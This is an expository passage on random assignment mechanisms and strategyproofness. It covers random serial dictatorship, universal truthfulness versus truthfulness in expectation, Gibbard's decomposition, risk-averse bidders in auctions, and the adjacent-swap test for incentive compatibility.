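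A designer who doesn't know how strongly people feel could ask them. Carroll gives an example in which asking helps, even though the designer's goal depends only on rankings. There is one agent and there are four outcomes, and the designer can toss a coin between a and d or between b and c. The designer wants an agent who ranks a > d > b > c to get the first toss, and one who ranks b > c > a > d to get the second. Either toss is acceptable for an agent who ranks a > b > c > d. Letting the agent choose a toss achieves the goal. A mechanism that collects only rankings must pick one toss for everyone with the last ranking. Neither toss stochastically dominates the other for these agents, because the first gives a better chance of a and the second rules out d. Whichever toss the designer picks, some of them will misreport their ranking to get the other.

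The problem arises only because the designer accepts more than one lottery. Carroll shows that if the goal specifies a single lottery for each profile of rankings, an ordinal mechanism can achieve it whenever a cardinal one can for all utilities. This follows from the equivalence, since the lotteries must then pass the dominance test.

Carroll also offers a more general defence of asking only for rankings. People may know how they rank the options but not how strongly they prefer one to another, and learning what others know could change how strong those preferences are. A student might care more about getting into one school rather than another after hearing what other families have found out. If a mechanism achieves the designer's goal however the agents' intensities depend on one another's information, then, under a mild technical condition, some ordinal mechanism does too. This holds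 even if the designer allows for only a tiny amount of such dependence.

This first theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, so it doesn't cover assignment, where such ties are common. Carroll extends the result to assignment by also requiring the mechanism to work for certain people who don't maximise expected utility. The case for collecting only rankings is strongest when the designer is unsure both how strongly people feel and how they weigh risks. A designer who is confident that people maximise expected utility, and who would accept any of several lotteries, may still do better by asking how strongly people feel.

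## How the mechanism's own randomness affects incentives

The dominance test depends only on each agent's assignment probabilities, not on how the organisers produce them. In practice, organisers often choose at random among deterministic rules, as RSD does when it draws an order of agents. Such a mechanism is strategyproof if every rule in the draw is strategyproof and no agent's report affects the probability of drawing each rule.

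### Mixing strategyproof mechanisms

Suppose a mechanism uses rule t with probability λₜ, and the organisers fix these probabilities before anyone reports. Take an agent with true ranking R and hold the other agents' reports fixed. Write Uₜ(R) for the agent's utility under rule t after an honest report, and Uₜ(R′) for their utility, on the same true scale, after a false report R′. Then

expected utility of truth − expected utility of the lie = Σ λₜ · [Uₜ(R) − Uₜ(R′)].

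If every rule is strategyproof, no bracket is negative, and since no probability is negative either, the sum can't be. This holds for every agent, every set of reports by the others, every lie and every consistent utility function, so the mixture is strategyproof. The rules don't have to be deterministic, so tossing a coin between two strategyproof lotteries also gives a strategyproof mechanism.

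Random serial dictatorship (RSD) draws an order of the agents uniformly at random and runs serial dictatorship in that order. Serial dictatorship is strategyproof for every order, because an agent's report changes neither their place in the order nor what is left when their turn comes, so RSD is strategyproof too. The same argument applies when some orders are more likely than others. If a college gave 90 percent of the probability to orders that start with final-year students, truthful reporting would still be a dominant strategy, though students who submitted the same ranking would no longer have the same chances.

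*Top trading cycles* can be randomised in a similar way. The organisers hand out the objects at random, and each agent points to whoever holds their favourite. At least one closed loop must form. The agents in it trade and leave, and the others repeat the process with the remaining objects. Each agent leaves with their favourite among the objects still remaining. Objects taken earlier left in loops that didn't include the agent, and no report by the agent could have broken those loops. The rule is therefore strategyproof for any initial allocation, so it is still strategyproof when that allocation is random.

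In the running profile, agent 1 ranks a > b > c, agent 2 ranks b > a > c and agent 3 ranks b > c > a. Of the six ways to hand out the objects, three end in the matching abc, two in acb and one in cab. RSD's six orders produce the same three matchings with the same frequencies. This equivalence holds in general, a result that Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023), in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*, credit to Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez and to Knuth. *Random Serial Dictatorship* extends it to every deterministic mechanism that is Pareto efficient, strategyproof and *nonbossy*, meaning that no agent can change what others get without changing what they get themselves. Randomly assigning agents to the roles in any such mechanism yields the RSD lottery.

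School districts often use *deferred acceptance*, in which students apply to schools in order of preference. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. For any fixed priorities, ranking honestly is weakly dominant for the students, who propose, but not for the schools. Walsh (2023) notes in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin* that schools often rank applicants only by broad categories, such as siblings first and then children from the district, and draw lots within each category. By the mixing result, honest ranking remains weakly dominant for the students as long as the lots don't depend on their rankings. The Boston mechanism violates this condition because students get priority at a school by ranking it first.

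### When reports affect the odds

Suppose the organisers of the three-agent draw notice that some orders work out better than others. They decide to keep only the orders that give the most agents their reported first choice, and to draw uniformly among these. Here is how agent 3 fares:

| Order of choosing | Honest b > c > a: first choices met | Agent 3 gets | False b > a > c: first choices met | Agent 3 gets |
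|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | c | 2 | c |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | b | 2 | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | c | 2 | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | c | 1 | a |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | b | 2 | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | b | 1 | b |

After an honest report, five orders remain, and agent 3 gets b in two of them. After the false report, four remain, and agent 3 still gets b in two. The lie therefore raises agent 3's chance of b from 2/5 to 1/2, and agent 3 gets c otherwise. The lottery after the lie stochastically dominates the one after the honest report, so any agent with agent 3's ranking gains from lying, however strong their preferences between the objects.

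Yet agent 3 never gains by lying within any single order. The lie changes the outcome only in the order 2, 3, 1, where it would give agent 3 their worst object. But agent 1 would then lose a, so the organisers discard that order, in which an honest agent 3 would have received only c.

When the odds depend on the report, the difference between truth and lie has an additional term:

Σ λₜ(R) · [Uₜ(R) − Uₜ(R′)] + Σ [λₜ(R) − λₜ(R′)] · Uₜ(R′).

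The first sum is the one from the mixing proof and can't be negative. The second can have either sign, because it measures what the agent gains or loses by shifting probability between rules. If agent 3's utilities for b, c and a are 1, t and 0, the first sum is t/5 and the second is −(1 + t)/10. The total is −(1 − t)/10, which is negative for every t below 1.

The odds could depend on the other agents' reports without affecting agent 3's incentives, as long as they don't depend on agent 3's own report. To protect every agent in this way, the odds can't depend on anyone's report.

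The rule that counts first choices is one of many ex-post efficient mechanisms. For any given profile, every efficient matching is the result of some serial dictatorship, so Brandt and colleagues describe every ex-post efficient mechanism as a random draw over orders of the agents, with weights that may change from profile to profile. RSD is the one that gives each order a weight of 1/n! in every profile.

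Agents can also influence a draw directly. In 2012 German prosecutors investigated transplant centres where doctors had exaggerated how ill their patients were, and organ donations fell by about 30 percent the following year. When Walsh later helped update an international system for matching organs, the mechanism had to be deterministic so that auditors could check it. Walsh proposes replacing the lottery with a game. In a version of RSD for three agents, each agent submits a ranking and a whole number from 0 to 5. The organisers add the numbers, divide by six and use the remainder to pick one of the six orders in which the agents can choose.

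This mechanism isn't strategyproof, because someone who knows the other numbers can choose their own so as to go first. But if even one agent picks a number uniformly at random, the remainder is uniform whatever the others do. If two agents do so, no agent can improve their chances by changing their number. Walsh shows that picking random numbers and ranking honestly is an equilibrium, which means that no agent gains by deviating if the others don't. Unlike under RSD, the agents have to trust one another to pick numbers unpredictably. Honest rankings remain optimal whatever the numbers, because every order yields a serial dictatorship. Ordering 1,000 students this way would need numbers with more than 2,500 digits, so Walsh also designed a shorter version for schools.

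### What an agent may know about the draw

RSD is universally truthful, so the organisers can draw the order and publish it before anyone submits a ranking. Babaioff and colleagues note that a universally truthful mechanism is the same as a lottery over deterministic strategyproof mechanisms, because fixing the coin tosses makes a random mechanism deterministic.

Proofs of universal truthfulness often hold the mechanism's random draws fixed and check that the resulting deterministic mechanism is truthful. *Size versus truthfulness in the House Allocation problem* (2014) uses this method for a randomised relative of RSD that draws a random number for each agent. Agents may be indifferent between some objects and may carry different weights. The mechanism always produces a Pareto efficient matching, and the largest possible total weight of matched agents is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58,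 times the mechanism's average.

Truthfulness in expectation guarantees an incentive to report truthfully only for agents who haven't seen the random draw, so the organisers must collect the reports before revealing it. Pycia and Ünver (2014) point out in *Decomposing Random Mechanisms* that this is a practical drawback. A designer may want to make the draw early, since a deterministic mechanism is usually easier to explain to participants.

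A designer can sometimes make a mechanism universally truthful without changing any agent's chances. The die procedure that reproduces RSD's chances isn't universally truthful, but drawing an order of agents is, and it keeps every agent's chances the same. Some other mechanisms have no such replacement.

### One agent, three objects and a biased coin

Suppose a mechanism assigns one of three objects to a single agent. It gives the agent their reported first choice with probability p and their reported second choice with probability 1 − p.

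An agent who ranks a > b > c and reports honestly gets a with probability p and otherwise gets b. The chance of getting a or b is already 1, so a lie can help only by raising the chance of a. That chance is p if the agent reports a first, 1 − p if second, and 0 if last. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof exactly when p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/2.

The next step is to find out when the mechanism is a lottery over deterministic strategyproof ones. With a single agent, a deterministic strategyproof mechanism must give the agent their favourite object from a fixed menu M, the set of objects that the agent can get by making some report. If an honest report ever brought a worse object, the agent could switch to the report that brings the favourite. Conversely, any mechanism that gives the agent their favourite object from a fixed menu is strategyproof.

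With three objects there are seven menus: three with one object, three with two, and one with all three. Suppose a lottery over menus gives the chances p and 1 − p for every ranking.

An agent whose menu contains only one object, say {c}, receives c even if they rank it last. Our mechanism never gives an agent their last choice, so these menus must have probability zero.

An agent whose favourite is a gets their second choice only when the menu lacks a, which leaves {b, c}. This menu must therefore have probability exactly 1 − p. The same argument for agents whose favourite is b or c gives {a, c} and {a, b} the same probability. The full menu gets whatever remains:

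| Menu | Probability | What an agent with a > b > c gets |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1 − p | a |
| {a, c} | 1 − p | a |
| {b, c} | 1 − p | b |
| {a, b, c} | 3p − 2 | a |

The probability 3p − 2 can't be negative, so p must be at least 2/3. When p is exactly 2/3, the organisers can remove one object at random and let the agent choose between the other two. An agent who learns which object was removed still has no reason to lie.

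Suppose a mechanism gives an agent their first choice of three objects with probability p and their second choice otherwise. When p is at least 1/2 but below 2/3, truthful reporting is optimal only if the agent reports before seeing the random outcome. With p = 0.6, for example, the organisers could roll a ten-sided die and give the agent their first choice on a roll of 1 to 6 and their second choice on 7 to 10. An agent who ranks a > b > c and sees an 8 will report b > a > c and get a. No other way of producing the same probabilities fixes this. If truthful reporting were optimal after every random outcome, the mechanism would be a lottery over menus, each a set of objects from which the agent gets their favourite, and the full menu would need a probability of −0.2, which is impossible.

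The gap grows with the number of objects. With m objects, honesty still requires only that p be at least 1/2. But a menu that lacks two objects would give some agent their third choice, so the lottery can use only the full menu and the m menus that lack one object. Each of those m menus must have probability 1 − p, so p must be at least 1 − 1/m. This minimum is 0.9 with ten objects and 1/2 with two, where the gap disappears.

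Pycia and Ünver found the case p = 1/2 with three objects, and called it surprising that a single agent is enough. Their proof follows a chain of rankings instead of counting menus. Suppose the mechanism were a lottery over deterministic strategyproof mechanisms. Then mechanisms with total probability 1/2 (group A) must give object a to the agent when she reports a > b > c, and the rest (group B) must give her b.

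- If the agent ranks a > c > b, group A must still give a, since the agent could get it by reporting a > b > c. Half the weight must fall on c, so group B gives c.
- If the agent ranks c > b > a, group B must give c, so group A gives b.
- If the agent ranks b > c > a, group A must give b, so group B gives c. But group B gives b after the report a > b > c, so the agent would lie.

This contradiction shows that no such lottery exists.

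Restricting the possible rankings can guarantee that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of deterministic strategyproof mechanisms. Pycia and Ünver prove this for the case where everyone knows how the agent ranks the real options, and the only private information is how far down the list the agent would rather take nothing. They write the conditions on a mechanism as linear inequalities. The mechanisms that satisfy these inequalities form a many-sided solid, and every point of the solid is a mixture of its corners. If the table of coefficients has a property called total unimodularity, each corner contains only zeros and ones and is therefore a deterministic mechanism. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem follows from the same property, which holds when the inequalities concern one table of chances but can fail when they also link the tables for different reports, as strategyproofness requires.

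The one-agent mechanism is wasteful, since it sometimes withholds the agent's favourite although nobody else wants it, but the gap also affects efficient mechanisms. For three agents and three objects, Brandt and colleagues used linear programming to find a corner of the set of strategyproof and ex-post efficient mechanisms that isn't deterministic, and they extended the example to any larger number. So although drawing with fixed odds among strategyproof rules always gives a strategyproof mechanism, some strategyproof and ex-post efficient mechanisms are not lotteries over deterministic mechanisms with the same two properties. The result also closed off one route to proving that RSD is the only strategyproof and ex-post efficient mechanism that treats equals equally.

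### Gibbard's mixtures

Gibbard proved in 1977 that a strategyproof voting lottery is a random mixture of schemes that are each either *unilateral*, meaning only one voter's ballot counts, or *duple*, meaning only two fixed alternatives can win. In one of his examples, a random draw picks two alternatives and a majority vote decides between them. A voter who lies can change the result only from the alternative they prefer to the one they like less.

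Gibbard's theorem applies to Pycia and Ünver's example, because one agent choosing among three objects is the same as one voter choosing among three alternatives. The two are consistent because any scheme with a single voter is unilateral, and the theorem allows unilateral components to be lotteries. It doesn't imply that these components can be broken down further into deterministic schemes.

In his proof, Gibbard measures how much an alternative x's chance falls when a voter moves it to the bottom of their ballot. The smallest such fall, across all possible ballots of the other voters, is the part of x's chance that this voter controls alone. Each voter's parts together form a unilateral scheme. Gibbard subtracts all these schemes, along with the chance that each alternative keeps when everybody ranks it last. In the remainder, the effect of a voter swapping two neighbouring alternatives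 depends only on how the voters rank those two against each other, so the remainder splits into contests between pairs.

The components become deterministic if there are at least three alternatives and the scheme never elects one that every voter ranks below the same other alternative. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. No duple scheme can be part of the mixture, because the voters might all prefer a third alternative to both members of the pair. If the voter in a unilateral scheme prefers x to y, the other voters might too, and y must then have no chance. Because the scheme ignores the other voters' ballots, it can never elect y when its voter prefers x. Each component is therefore a dictatorship, and the whole scheme draws a dictator with fixed odds.

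Any fairness comes from the mixing. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) notes that a duple scheme can't treat all alternatives alike if there are more than two, and that a unilateral scheme can't treat all voters alike unless it ignores the ballots or there is only one voter. A strategyproof scheme that treats all alternatives alike and all voters alike must combine components whose biases offset one another. RSD similarly balances different orders, since every serial dictatorship favours whoever goes first.

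### Auctions and attitudes to risk

In auctions, the difference between universal truthfulness and truthfulness in expectation also involves money. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) defines a mechanism as truthful in expectation if an honest bid always maximises the bidder's expected profit, which is the value of what they win minus what they pay. The definition assumes risk-neutral bidders, who value a sure profit of 32 as much as an 80 percent chance of 40.

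Consider a single bidder for an item worth v to them, with v between 0 and 100. A bidder who reports r wins with a chance of r percent and pays r/2 if they win. Their expected profit is

(r/100) · (v − r/2) = [v² − (v − r)²]/200,

which is largest when r = v. Suppose the item is worth 80. An honest bidder has an 80 percent chance of a profit of 40, or 32 on average. A report of 100 wins the item for certain at a price of 50, for a sure profit of 30. A cautious bidder may well prefer the sure 30, and so has a reason to lie.

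Strategyproofness in random assignment applies to risk-averse agents too, but an auction that is truthful in expectation guarantees only risk-neutral bidders that bidding truthfully is optimal.

For this reason many computer scientists preferred universally truthful auctions. Dughmi and Peres (2018) reply in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* that the auctioneer can insure the bidders instead. The auctioneer chooses the winner as before but changes the payments so that an honest bidder always earns their expected profit. In the example, the honest bidder now pays 48 after winning and receives 32 after losing, so their profit is 32 either way. Their average payment is still 32.

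Honesty is then optimal for every risk-averse bidder. An honest report brings a sure profit, while a lie brings one that may be risky and is no higher on average, because the average payments for each report haven't changed. The auctioneer doesn't need to know how risk-averse the bidders are.

Dughmi and Peres conclude that protection against risk aversion is no longer a good reason to insist on universal truthfulness, except for bidders who seek risk. They also list drawbacks. Losers may receive money, which is odd in an auction. The auctioneer must be able to calculate each bidder's expected profit, which isn't always feasible. If the goal is to maximise the bidders' total welfare, adding up their values already treats them as risk-neutral.

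The insurance doesn't help against a leaked draw. Suppose the auctioneer draws a number between 0 and 100, and the bidder wins if their report is at least that high. If the bidder learns that the number is 10, they can report 10 and pay 9.50 for an item worth 80 to them. Universal truthfulness would rule out this gain from misreporting. In assignment without payments, the possibility that participants learn the draw is the main reason to care about universal truthfulness.

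Requiring universal truthfulness can also reduce the total value a mechanism can guarantee. Dobzinski and Dughmi study a restricted type of auction for many identical items, in which a mechanism that is truthful in expectation can get as close as the designer likes to the maximum total value in a reasonable amount of computing time. No universally truthful mechanism can guarantee more than about half of that maximum without an exponential amount of communication.

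Babaioff and colleagues find a similar gap without payments when two agents divide m goods. A deterministic truthful mechanism that hands out all the goods can't guarantee both agents more than a fraction of order 1/m of their maximin share. A universally truthful mechanism picks a deterministic truthful mechanism at random, so the same limit applies to what it can guarantee in every draw. But a mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee both agents two thirds of their maximin share in every draw.

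### Drawing a matching from a table

RSD includes its own draw, but some mechanisms return only a table of probabilities. Mennle and Seuken, for instance, define a mechanism as a function from reports to such tables. The organisers then have to decompose the table into matchings with the Birkhoff–von Neumann method, and the probability of each matching depends on the reports. This dependence doesn't affect individual incentives, although it resembles the mistake in the draw that counted first choices.

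In that draw, changing the odds changed agent 3's chance of b. When the organisers instead start from a table of chances, the reports determine each agent's row, and every valid lottery over matchings must reproduce that row exactly. The organisers can therefore choose among these lotteries however they like, even based on the reports, without changing any agent's chances.

Babaioff and colleagues rely on this distinction when they also ask each agent how many of their top n goods fall short of a target fraction of their maximin share. Using the answers to decide who picks first changes the agents' chances, so some may gain by lying, but nobody gains if the mechanism uses the answers only to choose among lotteries that leave each agent's chances unchanged. One of their mechanisms draws the order at random and uses an order based on the answers only if the random one turns out badly. It isn't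 quite truthful, but the probability of using the answers is so small that a lie gains almost nothing.

The choice of lottery does affect how often one agent envies another. Suppose the table again gives three agents a one-third chance of every object, and agent 1 ranks a > b > c. If the lottery picks abc, bca or cab with equal probability, agent 1 prefers agent 2's object to their own only in the last case, so with probability 1/3. If it instead picks acb, bac or cba with equal probability, this happens in the last two cases, so with probability 2/3. *Envy-Free Decompositions of Random Assignments* (2026) studies how to choose the lottery with this kind of envy in mind.

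How a table is split into matchings can also affect efficiency. *Structure and complexity of ex post efficient random assignments* (2014) proves that even a table produced by RSD can sometimes be split into matchings that include an inefficient one. An organiser who splits such a table carelessly may therefore lose the ex-post efficiency that drawing an order guarantees. Deciding whether a given table can be split into efficient matchings at all is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Organisers running RSD have little reason to use the table, because drawing an order takes seconds, while even deciding whether an agent has any chance of a particular object is NP-complete, according to results that Brandt and colleagues cite.

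The choice of lottery doesn't affect whether a table is strategyproof, so it can't fix one that fails the dominance test. The agent who gains by lying under PS in the running profile would gain the same amount however the organisers turned the shares into matchings.

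## How an agent's chances may change when its report changes

There are more than a trillion ways to rank 15 objects, so comparing an honest report with every possible lie soon becomes hopeless. Fortunately, a designer only has to check the smallest lies. An *adjacent swap* exchanges two objects that stand next to each other in a ranking, as when someone reports a > c > b > d instead of a > b > c > d. A ranking of 15 objects allows only 14 such swaps. A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when every adjacent swap, by any agent and against any reports by the others, meets two conditions:

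- The agent's chances of all the objects outside the swap stay the same.
- The agent's chance of the object that they raised doesn't fall.

An agent's chances sum to one, so probability can move only from the object that the agent lowered to the one that they raised.

Both conditions hold in the running profile under RSD. When agent 1 reports b > a > c instead of a > b > c, 1/3 of its probability moves from a to b, and its chance of c stays at 1/6. Under PS, the same misreport also lowers its chance of c from 1/4 to 1/6, so PS does not satisfy both conditions.

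### Two statements of the test

Gibbard proved that a voting lottery is strategyproof exactly when it is *localized* and *nonperverse*. It is localized if a voter who ranks a set of alternatives above all others cannot change the set's total chance by reordering the alternatives inside it or those outside it. It is nonperverse if a voter who moves an alternative up one place never lowers its chance of being chosen.

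Nonperversity is the second condition above, and being localized amounts to the first. To see this, take an object z outside the swap, and let W be the set of objects that the agent ranks above z. W is at the top of the ranking both before and after the swap, and so is W together with z. If the mechanism is localized, the agent's total chance of getting an object from each of these two sets stays the same. The chance of z is the difference between the two totals, so it doesn't change either.

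Conversely, suppose that swapping two adjacent objects in an agent's ranking never changes its chances of getting any other object. If two rankings have the same set of objects at the top, adjacent swaps can turn one into the other, each between two members of the set or two non-members. Neither kind of swap changes the agent's total chance of getting an object from the set, so the mechanism is localized.

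Mennle and Seuken divide the test into three axioms for assignment mechanisms. Consider a swap that raises b above a.

- *Upper invariance*: the swap doesn't change the agent's chance of any object that they rank above both a and b.
- *Lower invariance*: the swap doesn't change the agent's chance of any object that they rank below both.
- *Swap monotonicity*: either the agent's chance of b strictly rises, or none of their chances changes.

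The two invariance axioms together make up the first condition. When they hold, a swap can move probability only between a and b, so if the chance of b stays the same, nothing changes. Swap monotonicity is then equivalent to nonperversity. Without the invariance axioms, swap monotonicity is stronger, because it also rules out a swap that changes the chance of another object but not the chance of b.

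### How each axiom can fail

Swap monotonicity fails, for example, in a mechanism with a single agent that hands over the object the agent lists second two times in three, and the object it lists first only one time in three. If an agent who ranks a > b > c reports b > a > c, its chance of b falls from 2/3 to 1/3, even though it ranked b higher. Its chance of a rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so every agent does better by swapping its top two choices.

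Swap monotonicity isn't enough for mechanisms that use lotteries. Mennle and Seuken give the example of an agent who ranks a > b > c > d and considers swapping b and c:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, a > b > c > d | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| False report, a > c > b > d | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

When the agent raises c, its chance of getting c rises from 0 to 1/2, as swap monotonicity requires. But the swap also gives it a chance of getting a and removes the risk of getting d, so both invariance axioms fail. The chance of getting its first choice rises from 0 to 1/2, one of its top two stays at 1/2, and one of its top three rises from 1/2 to 1. The false report's lottery therefore stochastically dominates the honest one, and every agent with this ranking gains by lying.

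Upper invariance matters in practice when agents can choose to receive nothing, because they can then shorten their lists by ranking "nothing" above some objects they find acceptable. Under most reasonable mechanisms, upper invariance holds exactly when shortening a list this way never helps the agent.

When students apply to schools under deferred acceptance, a school can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose schools A and B have one seat each. Student 1 prefers A and student 2 prefers B, but A prefers student 2 and B prefers student 1. If everyone reports truthfully, both students get their favourite school and A gets its second choice. If A instead declares student 1 unacceptable, student 1 applies to B, which drops student 2, who then applies to A. By swapping student 1 with an empty seat in its ranking, A has raised its chance of getting student 2, whom it ranks above both, from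 zero to one.

This swap doesn't violate nonperversity, since A has no chance of an empty seat before or after it. It does violate swap monotonicity, because A moved the empty seat up and A's other chances changed, but A's chance of the empty seat did not rise. Mennle and Seuken show that any profitable lie under a deterministic mechanism implies a violation of swap monotonicity somewhere. Without lotteries, a chance that strictly rises must go from 0 to 1. So if a swap changes the agent's assignment, swap monotonicity means that the agent gets the raised object after the swap. Applying the axiom to the reverse swap shows that the agent got the lowered object before it. The other objects have a chance of zero both times, so the two invariance axioms follow.

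PS fails only lower invariance. When agent 1 reports honestly, it eats a until a runs out at time 3/4, and then eats c. If it falsely ranks b first, the three agents finish b at time 1/3, but a lasts until 5/6, so agent 1 has less time to eat c. Mennle and Seuken build a weaker form of strategyproofness on the two axioms that PS satisfies.

### Why the test is exact

First, strategyproofness implies the two conditions. Let R be a ranking with object x in place k and y directly below it, and let R′ be the same ranking with x and y swapped. For every j except k, R and R′ have the same set of top j objects. An agent whose true ranking is R can't gain by reporting R′, so reporting R gives at least as high a chance of getting an object in that set as reporting R′ does. An agent whose true ranking is R′ can't gain by reporting R, so reporting R′ also gives at least as high a chance as reporting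 R, and the two chances are equal.

When an agent changes its report R by swapping x with y, the object ranked just below it, only the chances of x and y can change. The chance of any object is the total chance of the objects ranked down to and including it, minus the total chance of those ranked above it. For every object except x and y, the swap leaves both totals unchanged. The top k objects of R, where k is the rank of x, include x but not y, and dominance at R means that their total chance can't be higher after the swap. The swap therefore can't raise the chance of x or lower the chance of y.

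The other half of the proof has to show that larger lies don't pay if the two conditions hold. Gibbard breaks a large lie into adjacent swaps. Suppose an agent truly ranks a > b > c > d and considers reporting c > a > d > b. Start from the truth and move the lie's first choice, c, up to the top, past b and then past a. The lie's second choice, a, is now in the right place. Then move d up past b:

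a > b > c > d → a > c > b > d → c > a > b > d → c > a > d > b

Every swap in the chain raises an object past one that the agent truly prefers, because the objects that haven't moved yet are still in their true order. By the two conditions, each swap either changes nothing or moves probability from a truly better object to a truly worse one. No swap can raise the agent's expected utility, so the whole lie can't either.

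The argument applies the two conditions at every ranking in the chain, not only at the agent's own. An agent may therefore gain from a large lie even if they would not gain from any adjacent swap in their own ranking. In that case, an agent with some other ranking must gain from an adjacent swap.

Carroll (2011), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, reaches the same conclusion by moving in a straight line from utilities u that fit the true ranking to utilities v that fit the lie. The points on the line are averages of u and v, with the weight on v increasing along the way. The difference between two objects' utilities changes at a constant rate, so each pair of objects swaps places at most once. Mennle and Seuken (2015) explain in *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness* that v can be chosen so that no two swaps happen at the same point. The rankings along the line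 then form a chain of adjacent swaps, each of which goes against the agent's true preferences. The same method shows that in mechanisms that ask for utilities, nobody can gain from a large misreport if nobody can gain from a slight one, provided that the possible utility functions include every weighted average of any two of them.

For three agents and three objects, the test reduces the 3,240 comparisons counted earlier to 648 pairs of neighbouring rankings. It also rules out some ways around the impossibility results. For example, a school district might be able to detect wildly false rankings but not small distortions. Carroll points out that this doesn't help, because any mechanism that is safe against small distortions is also safe against large ones.

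Other researchers have looked for voting rules under which finding a lie that helps the voter takes too much computation. But if a rule's outcome is easy to compute, a voter can quickly try every adjacent swap, and if the rule can be manipulated at all, some voter in some situation will gain from one. Such situations may be rare, so a rule could still be hard to manipulate most of the time.

Checking only adjacent swaps guarantees less when the designer protects only some agents. Set the value of the worst object to zero, and suppose the designer protects only agents who value each object at most r times as much as the next better one. Even if none of these agents can gain from an adjacent swap, some may still gain from larger lies. Mennle and Seuken prove that honesty is certain to be optimal only for agents who meet the stricter condition with r² in place of r. With r = 1/2, for example,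 each object must be worth at most a quarter as much as the next better one. No exponent smaller than 2 works in general when there are at least four objects. At r = 1, the condition excludes nobody and r² equals r, so checking adjacent swaps is enough.

### When some rankings are impossible

The chain of swaps may pass through rankings that the mechanism doesn't accept, but this isn't always a problem. Suppose flats a, b and c run from small to large, and everyone likes a flat less the further it is from their ideal size. Only four rankings are possible: a > b > c, b > a > c, b > c > a and c > b > a. Each differs from the next by one adjacent swap, so the argument still works. Cho (2016) shows in *Incentive properties for ordinal mechanisms* that adjacent swaps are enough for these *single-peaked* preferences, for their mirror image, where people like a flat more the further it is from a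 worst point, and for the set of all rankings.

The test is useless if the possible rankings are too far apart. Cho gives an example in which everyone ranks either a > b > c > d or the exact reverse. These two rankings are not an adjacent swap apart, so any mechanism passes. An agent with the first ranking gets the chances (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0) by reporting honestly and (0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) by lying. Lying raises the chance of getting one of the top two objects from 0.4 to 0.6, which is enough to tempt some agents.

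Even when swaps connect all the accepted rankings, the test can miss a profitable misreport if the route between two rankings is a detour. Suppose a mechanism accepts every ranking of three objects except a > c > b. An agent who reports c > a > b receives a, and every other accepted report gives them b. The only permitted swap that changes the outcome is between c > b > a and c > a > b, and it gives the agent whichever object they raised. The mechanism therefore passes the test, but an agent who ranks a > b > c can get their favourite by reporting c > a > b.

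The direct route from the truth, a > b > c, to the lie, c > a > b, runs through the missing ranking a > c > b. The only other route goes through b > a > c, b > c > a and c > b > a, so it reverses a and b and later restores their true order. That last swap moves probability towards a, the better of the two objects. Cho proves that checking adjacent swaps is enough to establish strategyproofness if any two possible rankings are connected by a chain of such swaps that never reverses the same pair twice, a condition from Sato's work on deterministic mechanisms. Cho also cites Sato's finding that this test can fail, even without lotteries, when agents may be indifferent between objects.

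### Larger lies do more harm

The chain also allows a comparison of lies with one another. One lie is larger than another if it contains all the same reversals of true preferences and at least one more. Here are agent 1's chances under RSD in the running profile, as the lie grows one swap at a time:

| Agent 1's report | a | b | c | Effect of the latest swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c (true) | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 | |
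| b > a > c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 moves from a to b |
| b > c > a | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 moves from a to c |
| c > b > a | 1/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/3 moves from b to c |

Each row stochastically dominates the next one. Cho proves that this holds under every strategyproof mechanism if the possible rankings meet the condition on chains. Under strategyproofness, then, the truth is at least as good as any lie, and many of the lies can also be ranked against each other.

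The number of swaps alone doesn't determine the harm, though. Suppose agent 1 prefers a > b > c and chooses second in a serial dictatorship, after someone who takes a. Reporting a > c > b takes one swap and leaves agent 1 with c instead of b. Reporting b > c > a takes two swaps and does no harm, because agent 1 still gets b. Neither lie's swaps include all of the other's, so Cho's result doesn't apply to this pair.

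The test also explains Cho's earlier theorem that a mechanism is strategyproof if two extreme kinds of agent can't gain by lying. If agents who care most about getting their favourite never gain from an adjacent swap, the mechanism satisfies upper invariance and swap monotonicity. If agents who care most about avoiding their last choice never gain from one, it satisfies lower invariance and swap monotonicity. Together, these conditions imply all three axioms. The argument relies on adjacent swaps, which are missing from Cho's example with two opposite rankings. There, neither extreme kind gains by lying, but the mechanism isn't strategyproof.

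### One number for each set of objects

The two conditions lead to a compact description of an agent's chances under a strategyproof mechanism. With the other agents' reports fixed, let g(S) be the agent's chance of receiving an object in the set S when they rank all of S above everything else. Under a strategyproof mechanism, this chance doesn't depend on how the agent orders the objects within S or outside it, because the mechanism is localized. PS has no such function, because the chance can depend on the order within S. In the running profile, when agent 1 ranks a and b as their top two objects, their chance of getting one of them is 3/4 if a is first and 5/6 if b is first.

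Given g, we can calculate the agent's chances after any report. If S is the set of objects that the agent ranks above x, its chance of getting x is g(S ∪ {x}) − g(S). With 15 objects, 32,768 values of g replace a table of more than a trillion rows, one for each possible ranking.

The function must have two properties. Since chances can't be negative, adding an object to a set never lowers g. The second property comes from nonperversity. Suppose the agent ranks the objects in S first, then x, then y. Their chance of y is g(S ∪ {x, y}) − g(S ∪ {x}). If they swap x and y, it becomes g(S ∪ {y}) − g(S). Raising y can't lower its chance, so

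g(S ∪ {y}) − g(S) ≥ g(S ∪ {x, y}) − g(S ∪ {x}).

Adding y to a set increases the function's value by at least as much as adding y to the same set with x included. Functions with such diminishing increments are called submodular.

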